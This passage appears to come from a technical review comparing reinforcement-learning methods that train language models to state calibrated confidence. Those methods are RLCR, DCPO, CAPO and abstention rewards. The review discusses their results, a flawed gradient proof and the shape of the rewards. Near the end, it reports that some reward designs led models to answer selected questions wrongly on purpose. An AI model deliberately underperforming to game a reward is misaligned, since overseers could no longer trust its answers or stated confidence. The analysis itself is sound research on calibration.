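| GRPO, stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 | 0.556 |
| GRPO, classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 | 0.524 | 0.642 |
| C²GSPG, token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| RLCR, stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 |
| DCPO, stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

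DCPO kept GRPO's accuracy, and its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's. It improved more clearly on RLCR in ranking correct answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC. C²GSPG ranked answers nearly as well as DCPO on MATH-500 but had much higher calibration error, which rescaling might have reduced. All these AUROCs pool answers to different questions, and DCPO's group target teaches the model how often it solves each question, so much of DCPO's advantage may come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

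Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that the reward for confidence isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability doesn't always score best. Absolute error is lowest at the median of the targets, not their mean. If a model can't tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones and gets 2 in 8 right, three quarters of its targets are 0.125, so stating 0.125 scores best, although its chance of being right is 0.25. If it gets 6 in 8 right, stating 0.875 scores best, although its chance of being right is 0.75. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which they didn't use.

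In the DCPO ablations, an equal mix of the target's two parts did better than either part alone. The equal mix, which DCPO uses, had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, the lowest of the five weightings tested. With the group's share alone, accuracy was 60.5% and ECE was 0.209. With each answer's own correctness alone, accuracy was 58.7% and ECE was 0.138. A target that was three quarters group share had slightly higher accuracy than the equal mix, 61.1%, but its ECE was 0.167.

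Combining the two rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that a shared reward makes the two goals interfere with each other. But RLCR also uses a shared reward, and its ECE in the same experiments was 0.139. The combined version's high ECE must therefore be partly due to this particular confidence reward, perhaps because absolute error works badly when it also affects the reasoning tokens. The loss of accuracy is better evidence for separating the rewards, since both methods with shared rewards lost 3 to 4 points.

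Damani and colleagues also tried separating the rewards, with less success. They applied a Brier reward to only the analysis and confidence tokens of the finished RLVR model. Accuracy on HotPotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. DCPO trains the answers and the confidence together from the start, which may be why it ranked answers better. When Ma and colleagues trained the confidence off-policy, on answers that didn't come from the current model, accuracy fell to 56.3% and ECE rose to 0.223.

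### The claim of a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proposition about models whose average confidence in their answers to a question exceeds their accuracy, and whose confidence is positively correlated with correctness. They write that for such a model, the gradient that raises accuracy always points against the gradient that improves calibration. If this were true, any method with a single shared reward would face a trade-off between the two.

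Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the model's confidence in the answer. Average accuracy, a, is the mean of R, and average confidence, C, is the mean of φ. The calibration loss compares C with a, and both change as the model learns, but the printed gradient includes only the change in C. The full proof in the appendix defines the loss as a function of confidence and accuracy, but it also treats accuracy as fixed when differentiating.

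With the squared loss (C − a)², the missing term reverses the result. Following the same natural-gradient calculation as the paper, a small step towards higher accuracy changes a in proportion to Var(R) and C in proportion to Cov(R, φ). The loss therefore changes in proportion to

2(C − a) × [Cov(R, φ) − Var(R)]

An overconfident model has C > a, so there is a conflict only if the covariance exceeds the variance. But

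Var(R) = a(1 − a)

Cov(R, φ) = a(1 − a) × (mean confidence in right answers − mean confidence in wrong answers)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the difference in the last bracket can't exceed 1 and the covariance can't exceed the variance. The covariance equals the variance only if every right answer has confidence 1 and every wrong one has confidence 0, and then the model isn't overconfident. So a step towards higher accuracy always lowers this loss for an overconfident model.

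If we treat the invented model B's 100 answers as samples for a single question, its mean confidence is 0.958 in right answers and 0.914 in wrong ones. The covariance between confidence and correctness is therefore about 0.011, while the variance of correctness is 0.25. A step that raises accuracy by 2.5 points raises average confidence by only about 0.1 points, so the gap between them shrinks. The gap also shrank in most of Ma and colleagues' GRPO runs, where ECE fell because accuracy rose.

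This calculation keeps their assumption that the confidence in each answer stays fixed while the model changes how often it gives that answer. But token probabilities change during training, and their general sharpening can raise C by more than the formula allows. This could create a real conflict, but the proposition doesn't describe it.

RLCR's reward points to a different source of tension. Under the Brier penalty alone, a right answer scores 2c − 1 more than a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so the penalty favours accuracy when c is above one half and works against it when c is below. The proposition places the conflict in overconfident models, but here it arises when the model states low confidence, as a well-calibrated model should on hard problems. DCPO's separation may help because it keeps the value of a right answer the same whatever confidence the model states.

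### A pairwise loss on log probabilities

Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), the method from Wang and colleagues, doesn't ask for a stated confidence. It changes the advantages so that right answers should end up with higher mean log probabilities than wrong answers to the same question. As their theorem about GRPO shows, a GRPO step can be written as a linear loss on the gap t between a right and a wrong answer. CAPO replaces this with the logistic loss

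ln(1 + exp(−t/τ))

where τ is 0.6 for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Each pair then affects the update in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(t/τ)). With τ = 0.5, a pair in which the wrong answer is ahead by 0.4 has weight 0.69, and a pair in which the right answer is ahead by 0.4 has weight 0.31. GRPO would weight them equally.

This difference fades if training compresses the log probabilities into a narrow range. For two answers with log probabilities of −0.05 and −0.06, the weight is 0.495 if the right answer is more probable and 0.505 if the wrong one is. The update is then almost the same as GRPO's, apart from its overall size. CAPO probably has most of its effect early in training, or on questions where the gaps between log probabilities are still large.

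The training also skips correct answers with a perplexity above 2.5 under the starting model, on the assumption that they are lucky guesses, and wrong answers with a perplexity below 1.05, which may be almost correct. The second filter removes the wrong answers in which the starting model was most confident. Without the two filters, however, entropy rose slowly during training and accuracy stopped improving.

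CAPO ranked answers much better than GRPO. On AIME 2025, its within-question AUROC was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for GRPO. AIME 2025 has few problems, but CAPO also had higher AUROC on the other five benchmarks, with similar accuracy. Adding the filters to GRPO without the new loss didn't raise AUROC. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that GRPO's advantages harm ranking because they don't depend on confidence, though their theorem doesn't prove it.

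They also plotted precision against coverage on all six benchmarks, letting the model abstain when perplexity was too high. CAPO's curve lay above those of GRPO and its sequence-level variant GSPO for both model sizes. CAPO and GRPO were close at full coverage because their accuracies were similar. CAPO's advantage appeared once the models could decline some questions. SimKO, another variant of GRPO, was precise at low coverage but lost precision as coverage grew, because its accuracy was lower.

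Better ranking should also help choose among several samples. CAPO's accuracy on the two AIME sets was 5 points above GRPO's for both model sizes when each problem had 16 answers and votes were weighted by token probability. That difference is only three problems out of 60, so it is weaker evidence than the AUROC.

### Rewards for abstaining

A reward can also directly train a model to decline questions. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

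The quiz is closely related to RLCR. Suppose the model states a confidence c, an examiner then draws a threshold t at random, and the answer counts only if c is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz over thresholds in this way never gives the model a reason to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose. If the thresholds have density 2(1 − t), which makes low ones more common, the average score for a right answer is

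∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

and for a wrong answer it is −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for a whole range of penalties for error, while a reward with one fixed threshold prepares it for one.

Damani and colleagues tested a fixed abstention threshold on HotPotQA, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below one half. The model's ECE was 0.31, slightly better than RLVR's 0.37 and far worse than RLCR's 0.03. But to measure ECE, they told the model never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which its training had never required. The test shows that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to state good probabilities. The published comparison doesn't cover how well the model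 abstained.

Such a reward could also slow learning. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 27.5% of AIME 2024 problems in Ma and colleagues' tests. A model with that accuracy would do best to abstain on most of the problems, so it would produce few of the right answers that reinforcement learning needs. Damani and colleagues raise the same concern about exploration.

### The shape of the reward

Many rewards share RLCR's two incentives, to state the true probability and to give the best answer. Tan and colleagues work out which ones do. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They show that the slopes must satisfy

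f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

for every confidence c, and that at the lowest confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The ordinary correctness reward passes only in a weak sense, because it makes every stated confidence equally good, including the true one.

Rewards that meet the condition can still differ in how much they penalize errors in stated confidence. The table shows the expected loss from stating 0.9 or 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7, for three of the rewards that Tan and colleagues define. In the first, f and g are based on logarithms that flatten out at high confidence. The last sets f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c).

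| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR's Brier reward | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

All three rewards are highest at 0.7, so a model that learned perfectly would state 0.7 under each. The differences matter when learning is incomplete. Tan and colleagues trained models on HotPotQA and mathematics problems and report that stated confidence tended to lean in the direction that each reward penalizes less. A developer who worries more about confident errors than about excessive caution could therefore choose a reward like the hybrid. Tan and colleagues also found that rewards without the second incentive sometimes led models to answer selected questions wrongly on purpose, in ordinary datasets as well as toy problems.

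### Calibration error, ranking and abstention

The trials measure different things, so they don't produce a single winner.

| Remedy | ECE | Ranking across questions | Ranking within a question | Results with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Lower on familiar topics | Better on familiar topics | Not reported | Not reported |
| RLCR | Lower | Better | Better weighted voting, no AUROC | Not reported |
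| DCPO | Lower | Better | Not reported | Not reported |
| CAPO | Not reported | No AUROC across questions | Better | Higher precision at the same coverage |
| Reward for abstaining | Slightly lower | Somewhat better | Not reported | Not reported |

RLCR and DCPO produce a confidence number that a user can compare directly with a threshold based on the consequences of a wrong answer or no answer. CAPO's perplexity is not a probability of being correct, so someone who wants to answer only when that probability is above 75% would first have to fit a rescaling on labelled questions. The rescaling would leave CAPO's better ranking intact. RLCR's numbers also need checking against labelled questions on an unfamiliar subject, where its average ECE was still 0.21 after training on HotPotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics.
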